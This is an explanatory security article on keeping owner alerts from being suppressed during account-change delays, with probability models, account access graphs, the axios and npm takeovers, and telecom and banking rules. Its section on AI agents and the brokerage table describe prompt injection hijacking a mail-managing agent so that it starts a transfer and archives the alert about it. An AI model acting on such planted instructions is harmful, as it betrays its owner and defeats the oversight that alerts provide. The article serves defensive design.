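# Keeping owner alerts out of attackers' reach during security delays

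## What a security delay needs from the owner

Account takeover happens when someone other than the owner gains working control of an account, such as an email mailbox, a bank login, a games profile or a cryptocurrency wallet. The intruder may have tricked the owner into typing a password into a fake page, guessed the password, or picked up a phone with the account still open. Trail of Bits' *Account Takeover Recommended Practices* (2025), a guide for executives and engineers, describes several overlapping controls against account takeover. Most such controls try to keep the intruder out. A security delay, which makes a sensitive action wait a set time before taking effect, is for cases where they have failed.

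Sensitive actions are those that are hard to undo or that help lock the owner out, such as replacing the recovery phone number, switching off a second login step or moving money. The waits vary widely. On the games platform Roblox, they typically last several hours (*Delayed Actions*). The Singapore bank GXS holds account changes for 12 hours (*How will the cooling-off period protect me?*). Google delays account recovery requests by 6 hours to 30 days, depending on how risky the request looks (*Learn why your account recovery request is delayed*). Microsoft imposes a 30-day wait when someone replaces all the phone numbers and addresses it uses to verify the owner (*What does “Security info change is still pending” mean?*).

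A security delay gives the owner time to object, but the owner can object only if they know about the action. The service therefore sends an owner alert, a message telling the legitimate owner that a sensitive action is pending or has happened. It sends the alert through an alert channel, such as email, text message, app notification, phone call or letter.

Without the delay, a hijacker would usually have time to exploit an account before its owner recovered it. In *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, Bursztein, Benko and colleagues (2014) studied people who hijacked Google accounts by hand between 2011 and 2014. The researchers submitted 200 decoy logins to phishing pages, and hijackers tried a fifth of them within 30 minutes. Once inside a real account, a hijacker took 3 minutes on average to decide whether it was worth exploiting. In a sample of 5,000 recovered accounts, 22% were back with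 their owners within an hour, but half took about 13 hours or more. These figures are over ten years old. They also leave out owners who never recovered their accounts, so the real gap was presumably wider.

### When silence counts as consent

Some services use a self-expiring delay, which lets the action go ahead unless someone objects. Others use an approval hold, which blocks the action until the owner approves it.

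Microsoft's 30-day wait ends without any action from the owner. In *How to cancel an unauthorized ‘security info replacement’?* (2024), a post on the company's forum, a user pasted in the two alerts they had received, dated 30 May and 13 June 2024. The second gave the stranger's email address that was about to replace the user's own, the time of the change (29 June, 1:04 AM GMT) and a link for anyone who had not requested it. If the user had read neither message, the change would have gone through at that time.

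Bron's *Security settings and changes review*, a help page for a crypto wallet, describes both designs. In a workspace with several members, a second member must approve a change of privileges, and the request never expires. That member's approval takes the place of the owner's. A sole owner has no colleague to ask, so changes that weaken security take effect automatically after 48 hours.

One decent reason to accept silence is that people lock themselves out. In *SoK*, a survey of web authentication, Blessing, Anderson and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme version, proposed by Orsini and colleagues, in which anyone who knows the account name may request access. An owner who is still logged in sees the request and rejects it, while an owner who has lost every device can request access and get back in when the delay ends, because nobody rejects the request. Blessing and colleagues doubt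 that such a scheme would ever suit the general public, mainly because a dead or incapacitated owner couldn't reject a request either.

When an owner doesn't respond, the service cannot determine whether they received the alert. Suppression is anything an attacker does to keep an alert from reaching the owner or being noticed. Once suppression succeeds against a self-expiring delay, the attacker only has to wait for the service to complete the delayed action on schedule.

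In *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023), researchers asked websites to restore their access to accounts after they had lost the second login factor. In three cases, about 4% of the accounts, the site switched off the second factor after a wait of 3 to 14 days, during which it sent several reminders and warnings. The warnings went to the account's primary email address, which the researchers had generally also used to make their requests. An intruder with access to that mailbox could have made the request, received every warning and ignored them.

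Some requests do not succeed automatically when the delay ends. On Roblox, the requester has to come back and complete the action, though this hardly hinders an attacker who is still signed in. Google decides at the end of the delay whether the requester is the owner. In one test for *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024), Google notified the owner and after 48 hours emailed a reset link to an address the requester had just supplied. A later attempt with the same account, browser and IP address failed, so a request to Google can fail even if the owner doesn't respond to the alert.

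### From sending to cancelling

An alert can stop an attack only if the service sends it, a channel delivers it, and the owner sees it, understands it and acts on it before the delay ends. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor breaks security warnings into similar steps and offers them as a checklist for finding where warnings fail.

Sending the alert is the step most within the service's control. The digital identity guidelines of NIST, the US standards agency, require services to notify the account holder, or someone the holder has designated, of events such as an account recovery or a newly added means of login. Where the alert goes matters just as much, because an attacker who has just replaced the phone number on file will receive any alert sent to the new number. Alerts are likely to reach the owner through the old contact details, meaning the email address,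 phone number or postal address on file before the change.

Delivery can fail through interference, Cranor's term for anything that prevents a message from arriving as the sender intended. Its causes include malicious attackers, technical faults and noise, and at worst the receiver does not know there was a message. Messages that do arrive compete for attention, and people stop noticing the ones they see often. An owner may also understand that something is wrong but not know what to do about it. NIST requires clear instructions, including contact information, for recipients who say the event was not theirs.

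Cancelling also has to work. At Microsoft, people who removed their own security info need access to the old proofs to cancel the change, while anyone else has to report it through a separate link. At Roblox, objecting through the "No, it's not me" link also logs out the suspicious session. If an objection cancels only the one request, an intruder who is still logged in can file another.

Many owners miss an alert or do not act on it. Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, emailed 119 people about a login to their account that they had not made. Of these, 25 did not remember the email, and only 26 of the other 94 changed their password.

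### The chance of stopping an attack

Three probabilities are enough to describe the whole chain:

P(attack stopped) = P(an alert reaches the owner) × P(seen in time, given that it arrives) × P(cancelling works, given that it is seen)

The first factor covers sending and delivery. An alert does not count as reaching the owner if a mail server accepts it but the attacker's filter then discards it, whatever the delivery log shows. The third factor covers whether the owner understands the alert and acts on it before the deadline, and whether the service honours the objection. Each factor is conditional on the step before, so multiplying them does not assume that the steps are independent.

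If the three factors are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95, for example, their product is 0.51, so nearly half of attacks succeed even though no single step looks terrible. The 0.95 may be too high. In the experiment by Markert and colleagues, only 26 of the 94 people who remembered the alert acted on it. Using that rate, 0.28, as the third factor lowers the product to 0.15. The comparison is rough, since few people care much about an account they made for a study, and pressing a cancel button is less work than changing a password.

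A longer delay mainly raises the middle factor. Suppose the 0.6 is for a one-day delay, and an owner who has not yet seen the alert has the same 60% chance of seeing it on each further day. A two-day delay then raises the middle factor to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 and the overall chance to 0.72. A three-day delay raises them to 0.94 and 0.80. However long the delay, the overall chance cannot exceed 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

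If the attacker suppresses every alert, the first factor is 0, and so is the product, however long the delay lasts. If one alert in ten gets through, even an unlimited delay stops fewer than 10% of attacks, far below what a one-day delay achieves with working alerts. A second channel helps if it fails independently of the first. Two such channels that each work nine times in ten raise the first factor to 0.99. The second channel adds much less if the two have a shared dependency, meaning one account, device or phone number whose loss disables both.

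Physical security has long used the same arithmetic. The *EASI Model*, from a textbook on protecting buildings, combines the probabilities that an intruder is detected, that the alarm reaches the guards, and that they then respond in time. Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* defines the result as the probability that the guards arrive before the intruder has finished. Sandia's 2024 training slides count delay only from the moment of detection: "There is no delay without detection." With a self-expiring delay, the owner has the guards' role. The security writer Winn Schwartau uses a formula without probabilities, P > D + R, in which protection has to last longer than detection and reaction together. If the owner never learns of the attack, D has no limit and no delay is long enough.

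### What a delay can do without an alert

The zero applies only to attacks that nobody but an alerted owner would stop. Other people may notice an attack during the delay, or the owner may notice it by chance. Call the product above *a*, and let *q* be the chance that one of these other routes stops the attack. If the two are independent, the overall chance of stopping it is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). If *a* is 0.51 and *q* is 0.2, the overall chance is 0.61, and it is still 0.2 if every alert is suppressed. A longer delay can raise *q*.

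A service's own staff can check for signs of an attack during the delay. *Withdrawal restrictions after password changes*, a company help page, explains a 24-hour stop on withdrawals as time for the security team to look for unusual activity. If the owner signs in successfully during the delay, Google cancels a potential hijacker's recovery request, even if the owner hasn't read any alert.

Some owners discover a problem by checking their accounts. GXS describes its 12-hour delay partly as time for customers to review their account activity. MultiversX's *Why does it take 20 days to change a guardian* explains why owners on its blockchain network must wait 20 days to replace a guardian, a co-signer that protects an account. The network chose a long wait partly so that owners need not check their accounts daily. But moving funds to safety can take more than 10 days, which leaves fewer than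 10 to notice the problem, so an owner who checks every two weeks could still be too late.

A third party can also alert the owner. The hijackers whom Bursztein and colleagues studied often wrote to the owner's contacts with a story about being mugged abroad and a plea for a loan. A suspicious friend could have phoned the owner, so the emails often claimed that the phone had been stolen too.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Module 5*, a set of training slides on guarding nuclear sites, classes any delay before detection as deterrence, which it says is hard to measure and does not work on every adversary. Deterrence might work on a hijacker in a hurry. Hijackers of Google accounts gave up after a few minutes on accounts that did not look valuable enough, and a wait of several days would presumably make more accounts seem not worth the effort. But some of the same hijackers set up lookalike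 email addresses so that they could keep targeting a victim's friends after losing the original account, and an attacker would wait a month for a large enough prize.

### AI agents

Some owners now manage their messages through an AI agent, an AI system that acts for its owner through tools such as email, a browser or payments. An attacker may be able to take over the agent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an incoming email, so that it follows them as if they came from its owner. The result is a hijacked agent, which acts for the attacker with its owner's permissions. If those permissions cover both payments and the mailbox, the agent can start a transfer and archive the alert about it, which reduces the first factor in the formula to zero. An approval hold doesn't help if the service accepts a click in the mailbox as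 the owner's approval, because the agent can make that click. Preventing this requires a trusted path, a route between a person and a system that untrusted software can neither alter nor imitate.

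## Finding out which alert channels an attacker can reach

If a service sends owner alerts by email, text message and app notification, but anyone who controls the owner's mailbox can silence all three, an attacker only has to take over the mailbox. The service can check for this by listing its alert channels, working out what controls each one, drawing the links between the owner's accounts and devices, and marking what an attacker could take over or silence from each place they might start.

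### Listing the channels

A useful list of alert channels includes every route by which an alert could reach the owner, even those the service does not use yet, such as letters. It also gives the exact destination for each route, because "email" is too vague for an owner with two mailboxes, and a text message and a phone call are not fully separate if both go to the same mobile.

Checking a channel means listing what would let someone read, delete, redirect or switch off its alerts. Anyone signed in to a mailbox can read and delete its messages, and can usually set up a rule to delete them automatically. Attackers sometimes persuade a phone company to move a number to a new SIM card, which redirects its texts and calls. App notifications can be switched off on the phone and often in the service's settings too. Whoever collects the post can intercept a letter.

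An attacker who can only read messages on one channel can sometimes use them to suppress alerts on another. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) describes a passive attack that picks login codes out of text-message traffic. The owner presumably still receives the texts, so an alert sent by text would still work. But the attacker can use an intercepted code to reset the owner's email password and then delete alerts sent by email.

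Owners can forget some of their accounts. In *How Do Users Chain Email Accounts Together?*, Kraus, Švidroňová and Stobert (2021) asked 23 students to list their email accounts, and some forgotten accounts turned up in the recovery settings of others. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, a thesis from ETH Zurich, proposes collecting account information from the owner's email archive and from the data exports that privacy laws require. Earlier research reviewed in *The 2FA Illusion* (Wang, Arora and Reiter, 2025) found that help pages are a poor guide to what a website accepts as proof of identity. Trying a password reset is a safer way to find out.

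A service can't do all of this for its customers. Büttner and Gruschka (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* that a service cannot tell whether a customer's authenticator app, which generates login codes, is on the same phone that receives their texts. The service therefore has to map a few typical setups, while an owner or a company's security team can map the real one.

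### Drawing the links

Draw an arrow from one thing to another if holding the first helps someone get into the second. Suppose, as an illustration, that a brokerage can alert a customer through a main mailbox, a backup mailbox, its app, texts or calls to one mobile number, or letters. The links are as follows:

- The brokerage login needs only a password, and a link sent to the main mailbox resets it. Anyone signed in can switch off app notifications.
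- A code texted to the mobile number resets the main mailbox.
- A link sent to the main mailbox resets the backup mailbox.
- One laptop is signed in to both the main mailbox and the brokerage.
- An AI agent reads and files the mail in the main mailbox.

Suppose also that the brokerage sends alerts to the old contact details during a security delay. "Yes" below means an attacker with only that starting point can suppress the alert.

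| Alert channel | Stolen brokerage password | Controlled main mailbox | Hijacked phone number | Malware on the laptop | Hijacked agent with mailbox access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to main mailbox | No | Yes | Yes, by resetting the mailbox | Yes | Yes |
| Email to backup mailbox | No | Yes, by resetting it | Yes, through the main mailbox | Yes, through the main mailbox | Yes, if it can use or pass on a reset link |
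| App notification | Yes, in the brokerage settings | Yes, by resetting the brokerage password | Yes, through the main mailbox | Yes, in the open brokerage session | Yes, if it can use or pass on a reset link |
| Text message | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Phone call | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Letter | No | No | No | No | No |

A hijacked phone number is the worst starting point for the owner here, even though only two of the six alert channels use the number. The backup mailbox doesn't help against an attacker who controls the main one.

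Small changes in the setup affect which alerts an attacker can reach. If the customer uses the same password for the brokerage and the main mailbox, stealing it is as bad as controlling the mailbox. Malware on the phone, rather than the laptop, could suppress everything except the letter. An agent may also have access to more than a mailbox. *CredLeakBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle phishing, includes agents that monitor an inbox and have a vault of login details. An attacker who hijacks such an agent gets both the mailbox and the passwords, so the map should also include combinations of starting points.

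### Account access graphs

Six channels are few enough to check by eye, but most people have dozens of accounts. In 2019 Sven Hammann and three colleagues introduced account access graphs, which give such drawings exact rules. *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) defines one as a directed graph G = (V, E, C). The vertices V are accounts, devices and credentials such as passwords. Each edge in E runs from one vertex to another and has a colour from C. Edges of the same colour leading into a vertex come from things that someone needs together to access it, and different colours mark alternative ways to get access. An unlocked phone, for example, might have blue edges from the locked phone and the PIN, and red edges from the locked phone and a fingerprint, because either pair is enough to unlock it.

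It is then simple to calculate what an attacker can reach. Let S₀ be the set of things the attacker starts with, and repeat this step until nothing new appears:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ {v : all the edges of some colour leading into v start in Sₖ}

The set starts with the customer's phone number. The first round adds the main mailbox, the second adds the brokerage account and the backup mailbox, and the third adds nothing. A channel is within the attacker's reach if the final set contains anything that can delete, redirect or switch off its alerts. Hammann and colleagues use separate vertices for an open session and full account access, because an open session may not allow a password change. That distinction matters less for alerts, since an open mailbox session is enough to delete them.

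The calculation can also work backwards from a given account to find its access sets. An access set is a minimal set of vertices that is enough, directly or through further steps, to get into the account. For the customer's main mailbox, the phone number is an access set by itself. Comparing the access sets of different channels can reveal a shared dependency two or three steps back.

Büttner and Gruschka do the same with logical expressions. In one of their examples, an account opens to someone with a memorised password and either a tablet or a phone, or to someone with the phone alone:

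(memory AND (tablet OR phone)) OR phone = (memory AND tablet) OR phone

The shorter form shows clearly that the phone is enough. The researchers also grade security as low, medium or high. A login that needs several things together gets the grade of the strongest, and a login that accepts any one of several gets the grade of the weakest. Most of the 94 Google accounts they examined got a low grade, mainly because 76 had a recovery email address. The researchers graded every recovery mailbox low because they could not inspect it, so the result is a worst case.

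The second rule is reversed for alerts. An extra way to log in can only weaken an account because it gives attackers another option, whereas an extra alert channel is one more thing they have to suppress, unless compromising the other channels also compromises it.

Hammann and colleagues use the term *backdoor* for a recovery method that lets in an attacker whom the normal login would have stopped. Whether an account has one depends on the attacker. They looked for backdoors open to attackers who know passwords, have stolen a device, or can intercept texts or guess weak secrets such as security answers. The customer's main mailbox has a backdoor for anyone who hijacks the phone number.

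These graphs are static, but attackers change things as they go. The University of Birmingham's *Researchers unveil new way to counter mobile phone 'account takeover' attacks* describes a thief who moves a SIM card to another phone and reads the reset codes there. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a record of who can currently access what, and operations that change it. *PyTac*, a student report by Cooper (2024), gives the example of an attacker who knows a phone's password but cannot unlock the phone because they don't have it. One of the operations removes a person's access. This is useful for alerts because the owner can still see a warning if an intruder only reads the mailbox, but not if the intruder changes the password and signs the owner out.

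One of the researchers on this later work tried the method on his own devices and found that sharing an iCloud account with his wife had weakened his security. His settings were fine, but hers gave an attacker another way in. A map of alert channels should include anyone who shares an account with the owner.

### What real setups look like

Hammann and colleagues interviewed 20 people and drew a graph of 30 to 59 vertices for each. To find the most important vertices, they scored each one by the access sets it appeared in, with each set adding 1 divided by the number of vertices in it. A bank PIN in one graph scored 1 for a set containing only the PIN, 1/2 for a set of two and 1/3 for each of two sets of three, or about 2.17 in all. A device had the top score in 14 of the 20 setups, and in 8 of those it was the phone.

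All but two participants used text messages to recover an account or as a second login factor. Almost half had phones that displayed texts while locked, so a thief could read a reset code without the PIN. The analysis found backdoors that attackers could use by intercepting texts or stealing devices, but none that they could use by guessing weak secrets. Every participant only partly understood their own setup and underestimated how much depended on their email accounts and devices.

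A second mailbox is often a poor backup for alerts. Kraus and colleagues studied 23 students and found that seven had a loop in their email accounts, typically two mailboxes that could each be used to reset the other. An intruder in one can look up the recovery address in its settings and request a reset for the other, so sending an alert to both adds little protection. Of the 27 chains of linked accounts the researchers mapped, eight ended in a mailbox the student could no longer open, so the student would miss an alert sent there even if no attacker interfered.

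Both samples are small and young, so the proportions may not hold for other people. Büttner and Gruschka surveyed a wider range of ages and also found heavy reliance on phones. Losing a single thing could lock out 10 of the 94 Google users and 17 of the 91 Apple users, and in all but one of these cases that thing was their main phone.

Cutting links can also lock owners out. Radomirović notes in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* that people have lost access to important accounts and crypto wallets because links were missing. A customer who stops their phone number from being used to reset their mailbox password closes one route to the alerts, but may be locked out if they forget the password. It may be easier to leave the link in place and add an alert channel that doesn't depend on it.

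### Why email is usually the shared dependency

Most websites ask for an email address at sign-up and send a reset link there when someone forgets their password. *Hack for Hire* (Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes email as a root of trust for other accounts. The arrangement is cheap and familiar, and it relies on the email provider to keep intruders out.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, examined 239 popular websites and found that at 81.1% of them, access to the registered mailbox was enough to take over an account. At these sites, an attacker who controls the mailbox can delete the email alerts, reset the password, sign in and turn off any other alerts the settings allow.

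A second login factor can add little protection. Wang and colleagues note that *We've Disabled MFA for You* recovered 52.1% of the accounts in its lockout tests using only the registered mailbox. In their own 2024 study of 50 major websites, they found some where two-factor login was little or no more secure than a single factor.

Devices, rather than mailboxes, are usually the most central part of a setup, partly because a phone or laptop is already signed in to the mailbox. But an attacker in another country who can't pick up the owner's phone can still send a phishing email. Mirian and colleagues posed as customers of 27 services that offered to break into email accounts for a fee. Only five made a real attempt, mostly with tailored phishing messages, and the best of them captured the texted login code along with the password. The market was small and full of scams, but an attacker can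 clearly take over a mailbox even when it is protected by a texted code.

Newer login methods may concentrate the risk further. Passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys stored on a device, resist phishing well, but providers such as Apple and Google back them up to a cloud account so that people can recover them after losing the device. Blessing and colleagues see this as part of a trend towards single points of failure, and expect attackers to put more effort into an account as more depends on it. For many people, the Google account that backs up their passkeys also holds their mailbox.

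### What a shared dependency costs

Suppose that a service sends alerts through three channels, each of which reaches the owner in 80% of takeovers. If the channels fail independently, at least one alert reaches the owner in 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% of takeovers.

Now suppose all three channels depend on one mailbox, which attackers control in 30% of takeovers, and that controlling it lets them suppress all three. In the remaining 70%, the channels work as before, so the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.992, or 69.4%.

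A fourth channel that depends on the same mailbox and works equally well raises the figure from 69.4% to 0.7 × (1 − 0.2⁴) = 69.9%. Adding more channels of this kind can't raise it above 70%. If the service instead adds one outside channel that works only 60% of the time, whether or not the attacker has the mailbox, the figure becomes 1 − (1 − 0.694) × 0.4 = 87.8%. Even an outside channel that worked 2% of the time would add more than the fourth mailbox channel.

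It is hard to tell whether a channel is outside an attacker's reach. In the brokerage example, controlling the email account doesn't by itself give an attacker access to the owner's text messages, but an attacker who hijacked the phone number to get into the account controls both. If half of the attackers who control the account got in that way, adding text messages as the outside channel gives 78.8% instead of 87.8%. A letter would depend on neither the email account nor the phone number, but it would have to arrive before the delay ended.

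## Handling a change of contact email or phone number

An attacker who can't break into the owner's email or phone may still be able to redirect the alerts, because anyone signed in to an account can often change its email address or phone number in the settings. The attacker then receives later alerts, login codes and password-reset links, and the owner loses the usual way to recover the account.

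Bursztein and colleagues measured how often people who hijacked Google accounts by hand changed the recovery options, such as the secondary email address or recovery phone number. These hijackings were rare, at about nine a day per million active users, so the researchers compared samples of 600 high-confidence cases from October 2011 and 575 from November 2012. Hijackers changed the recovery options in 60% of the 2011 cases and 21% of the 2012 cases.

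In the meantime, Google had begun letting owners restore emails, contacts and settings that a hijacker had changed or deleted. The researchers think hijackers gave up on tactics that no longer worked. Mass deletion of emails fell even more steeply, from 46% to 1.6% of the cases in which the hijacker changed the password. Comparing two samples a year apart can't rule out other causes. The 2012 sample also came from recovery claims, so it leaves out owners who never noticed the hijacking. Still, the drop suggests that attackers change contact details less often when owners can easily reverse the change.

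Attackers still change the contact email on accounts they take over. In September 2025, phishers tricked the developer Josh Junon into entering his password and one-time code on a fake login page for npm, the registry where JavaScript programmers download shared code. According to Krebs on Security (2025), they changed the email address on his account, which locked him out for a while, and added malicious code to at least 18 popular packages. The security firm Aikido contacted him on the social network Bluesky, and he replied that he already knew.

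A service should treat a change of contact details as a sensitive action with its own security delay. It should alert the old contact details as soon as someone requests the change and let the owner cancel the change from that alert. It should also keep sending alerts to the old details for some time after the change takes effect, because an attacker may wait until then to do anything else.

### The axios takeover

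In March 2026 an attacker took over the npm account of Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of axios. Axios is a package for sending web requests and gets over 100 million downloads a week. The timeline below combines Saayman's post-mortem, which Solar Designer copied to a security mailing list (*Re*, 2026), with Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026).

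| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About two weeks before | Attackers posing as a company founder approach Saayman. They later invite him to a video call, where he installs a fake update that gives them remote control of his computer |
| 30 March, 23:59 | The attacker publishes a package containing malware |
| 31 March, 00:21 | The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1 from Saayman's account, which installs that package |
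| About 01:00 | The attacker publishes a second malicious version, 0.30.4. Users begin posting warnings on the project's GitHub page, and the attacker deletes them |
| 01:38 | Another maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, proposes a fix, tells users about the deleted warnings and contacts npm |
| 03:00 | A user posts a warning that stays up |
| 03:15 to 03:40 | npm removes the malicious versions (the two accounts differ on the time) |
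| 04:08 | Saayman acknowledges the takeover and begins investigating |

The registry kept evidence of the changed email address because npm stores a copy of the maintainers' contact details each time someone publishes a version. Datadog Security Labs found Saayman's Gmail address in the record for version 1.14.0 and an unfamiliar Proton Mail address in the one for 1.14.1. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) confirm in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* that the attacker controlled the new address, and they attribute the attack to a North Korean group. Anyone comparing the two records could have spotted the change, but only after the malicious version was published.

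The attacker had also taken over Saayman's GitHub account and used it to hide the warnings. Sharma (2026), in *Behind the Scenes*, recounts how a colleague at the security company StepSecurity posted a warning roughly 20 times, and the attacker deleted it each time until GitHub suspended the account. DigitalBrainJS couldn't shut the attacker out because Saayman's account had more permissions than his own. The messages that worked went straight to staff at npm and GitHub, where the attacker couldn't delete them.

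### npm's 72-hour hold

A similar takeover followed on 17 June 2026, when someone used a former Mastra contributor's npm account to publish malicious versions of 143 Mastra packages in under an hour and a half. SafeDep's *Mastra npm Scope Takeover* shows that the account had been dormant for 16 months and that its email address had changed from Gmail to Tutamail.

Later that month, GitHub, which runs npm, introduced a security delay for "high-impact" accounts, those responsible for the registry's most widely used packages. According to GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts*, an account becomes read-only for 72 hours if someone changes its email address or uses a recovery code to bypass the second login factor. npm sends an alert to the previous email address. During the hold, nobody can use the account to publish, manage access tokens or change team membership,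 but downloads continue.

GitHub designed the hold against an attacker who changes the email address, creates a new access token and then publishes malicious versions. GitHub describes the 72 hours as time for maintainers to respond and recover the account. But the hold is a self-expiring delay, so the account returns to normal automatically without anyone having to confirm the new address. GitHub tells owners who did not expect the hold to contact npm Support, and does not mention a link for cancelling the change.

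The hold should work well against phishers like those who tricked Junon, if they have the npm login but not access to the mailbox. The alert would reach the owner's real address, and the owner would have three days to act before the attacker could publish anything.

In September 2026 GitHub extended part of this protection to every npm account. Signing in with a recovery code now starts a 72-hour hold on publishing and other sensitive changes, according to GitHub's notice *npm extends recovery-code security holds to all accounts*. GitHub doesn't mention email changes or an owner alert in the notice. If someone else uses the code, the owner may learn of the hold only when they try to publish and can't, so an owner who publishes twice a year would probably miss it.

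### An attacker on the owner's computer

If npm's June hold had been in place in March, the attacker who changed Saayman's email address would have had to wait until about 3 April to publish. npm would have alerted his Gmail address, but the attacker had remote control of his computer. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland quotes Saayman as saying the attacker could have been "lifting sessions or cookies" from his browser. If he was signed in to Gmail there, the attacker could have deleted the alert soon after it arrived. Saayman might still have seen it on his phone first, or tried to publish something and found the account read-only. Otherwise, the attacker could have published when the hold ended.

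During the three days, outsiders would also have had little chance of noticing the takeover and warning the owner. StepSecurity noticed the real attack because its software scans new releases, and it flagged the malicious version as soon as it appeared. During a hold there is no release to scan, so the owner depends almost entirely on the one alert to learn of the takeover.

The attacker might not have triggered the hold at all. According to Sharma, they had stolen a long-lived access token from Saayman's computer, which was enough to publish axios directly. Someone with such a token doesn't need to change the email address. The attacker presumably changed it to slow Saayman's recovery or keep npm's messages from him.

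GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (July 2026) that tokens able to skip the second login factor would no longer be able to change an account's email address, password or login settings, probably from early August. This makes it harder to use a stolen token to take over the whole account, but someone who controls the owner's browser may have other ways to do so.

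Services can't treat malware on the owner's computer as rare. The Hacker News (2026) lists several other maintainers of widely used JavaScript packages whom attackers approached in the same way, through fake companies and fake video calls. Those who refused to install the "fix" escaped. An alert to the old email address protects an owner who made Junon's mistake much better than one who made Saayman's. The second owner would need an alert on a device other than the infected computer.

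### Rules for telephone companies and banks

eCFR's *Privacy of Customer Information* (2017), at 47 CFR 64.2010(f), requires US telephone companies to notify a customer immediately when someone creates or changes a password, an answer to a backup security question, an online account or an address of record. The company can leave a voicemail or send a text to the telephone number of record, or send mail to the address of record, but it must not send the notice to the new details.

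The carrier must not reveal the new details in the notice either. This protects a customer whose old address now belongs to someone else, but it also makes a fraudulent change harder to recognise. Microsoft does the opposite. Its alert about a pending change included the stranger's email address, which the owner could see at once was not theirs. A compromise is to show only part of the new address.

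An address of record is a postal or electronic address that the carrier has associated with the account for at least 30 days. Without this minimum, if an attacker changed the address twice in a row, the owner would receive only the first alert, because the second would go to the attacker's first address. The 30-day requirement keeps both of the attacker's new addresses from qualifying.

The minimum age also helps after a takeover. When the owner restores the original email address, the "previous address" is the attacker's. A service that alerts the previous address therefore warns the attacker that the owner is recovering the account, and may also send them a link to cancel the recovery. With a 30-day minimum, an attacker's address that has been on file for three days would not receive the alert.

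The rule is weak when an attacker has hijacked the phone number. The telephone number of record is the number of the phone service, so a text about a changed password goes to whoever has the SIM card. Mail to an old postal or email address would be safer, but the carrier can choose which method to use.

If a US card issuer receives a change of address and then, within a set period of at least 30 days, a request for a new card, it may not send the card until it has checked the change of address. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) allows the issuer to do this by notifying the cardholder at the former address, or by another means they agreed on earlier, and giving them a prompt way to report a false change. The issuer can also check the address by some other method.

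FindLaw's *Duties of card issuers regarding changes of address* contains a parallel version of the rule, which lets the issuer check the address when it first changes instead of waiting for a card request. The notice must be clear and separate from the issuer's regular correspondence, so a line at the bottom of a monthly statement would not qualify. But the rule sets no waiting time between the notice and the new card, and an issuer that sends both on the same day gives the cardholder little chance to object.

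Singapore's banks agreed on similar measures in January 2022, after a wave of phishing scams. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *MAS and ABS Announce Measures to Bolster the Security of Digital Banking* lists a notification to the customer's existing mobile number or email address "whenever there is a request to change" either one, so the banks send the alert before the change happens. Crowdfund Insider's *MAS, Association of Banks in Singapore Clamping Down on Phishing Scams* (2022) adds that key account changes would have a cooling-off period. Later that year, the banks began asking customers for additional confirmation of significant account changes, according to The Beat Asia's *MAS, ABS Roll Out More Security Measures for Digital Banking*.

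A bank could meet the January requirement by sending the alert only to the email address or only to the mobile number, but sending it to both is safer, whichever one is changing. An attacker who replaces the email address today may replace the phone number tomorrow, and the alert about the second change should go to both the old email address and the old phone number.

### How long to keep the old details

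Sending only one alert, at the time of the change, leaves an opening for a patient attacker. Suppose a broker holds email address changes for three days and transfers for two. An attacker asks to change a customer's email address, waits three days for the change to take effect, and then requests a transfer.

| Day | What the attacker does | If the broker drops the old address on day 3 | If the broker keeps alerting the old address |
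|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changes the email address | Alert goes to the old address | Alert goes to the old address |
| 1–2 | Waits | No new alert | No new alert |
| 3 | Requests a transfer when the hold ends | Alert goes only to the attacker's address | Alert goes to both addresses |
| 5 | Receives the money | The owner has had one alert | The owner has had two alerts |

If the customer has a 40% chance of reading each alert and acting on it in time, and the two chances are independent, keeping the old address raises the chance of stopping the transfer from 40% to 1 − 0.6² = 64%. The real gain could be smaller, since a customer on holiday on day 0 may still be away on day 3.

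Keeping the old address also makes alerts harder to suppress. An attacker needs only brief access to the old mailbox to delete a single alert, but if alerts can arrive for a month, the attacker has to keep that access for the whole month or leave a filter that deletes them. An owner who removes the malware or changes their email password in week two will receive the next alert.

To work out how long is enough, count the days from the request to change the address:

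- *H* is the length of the hold on that change.
- *D* is the delay on whatever the attacker does next.
- *N* is the day on which the owner would discover the takeover without an alert, perhaps by failing to sign in.
- *K* is the day on which the service stops sending alerts about new actions to the old details.

If the attacker requests the transfer before day *K*, the owner gets an alert. If the attacker waits until day *K*, the owner gets none, and the transfer takes effect on day *K* + *D*. The owner can stop it only if they have discovered the takeover by then, so *K* + *D* must be at least *N*:

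K ≥ N − D

*K* must also be greater than *H*. Otherwise the old contact details expire before the attacker can do anything else, and the owner hears only about the change of details.

For a customer who signs in once a month and would be locked out, *N* is 30. With a two-day delay on transfers, *K* has to be at least 28. The old address needs to stay active for up to two days beyond that so the customer can cancel a transfer requested just before the cut-off. A broker that drops the old address on day 3 would let the money leave the account on day 5, up to 25 days before the customer next signs in.

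On npm, publishing has no further delay once the hold ends, so *D* is 0 and *K* has to cover all of *N*. GitHub mentions only the alert at the start of the hold. If npm sends no others to the previous address, *K* is no greater than *H*, and an attacker who gets past that alert can publish on day 3 without the owner receiving another.

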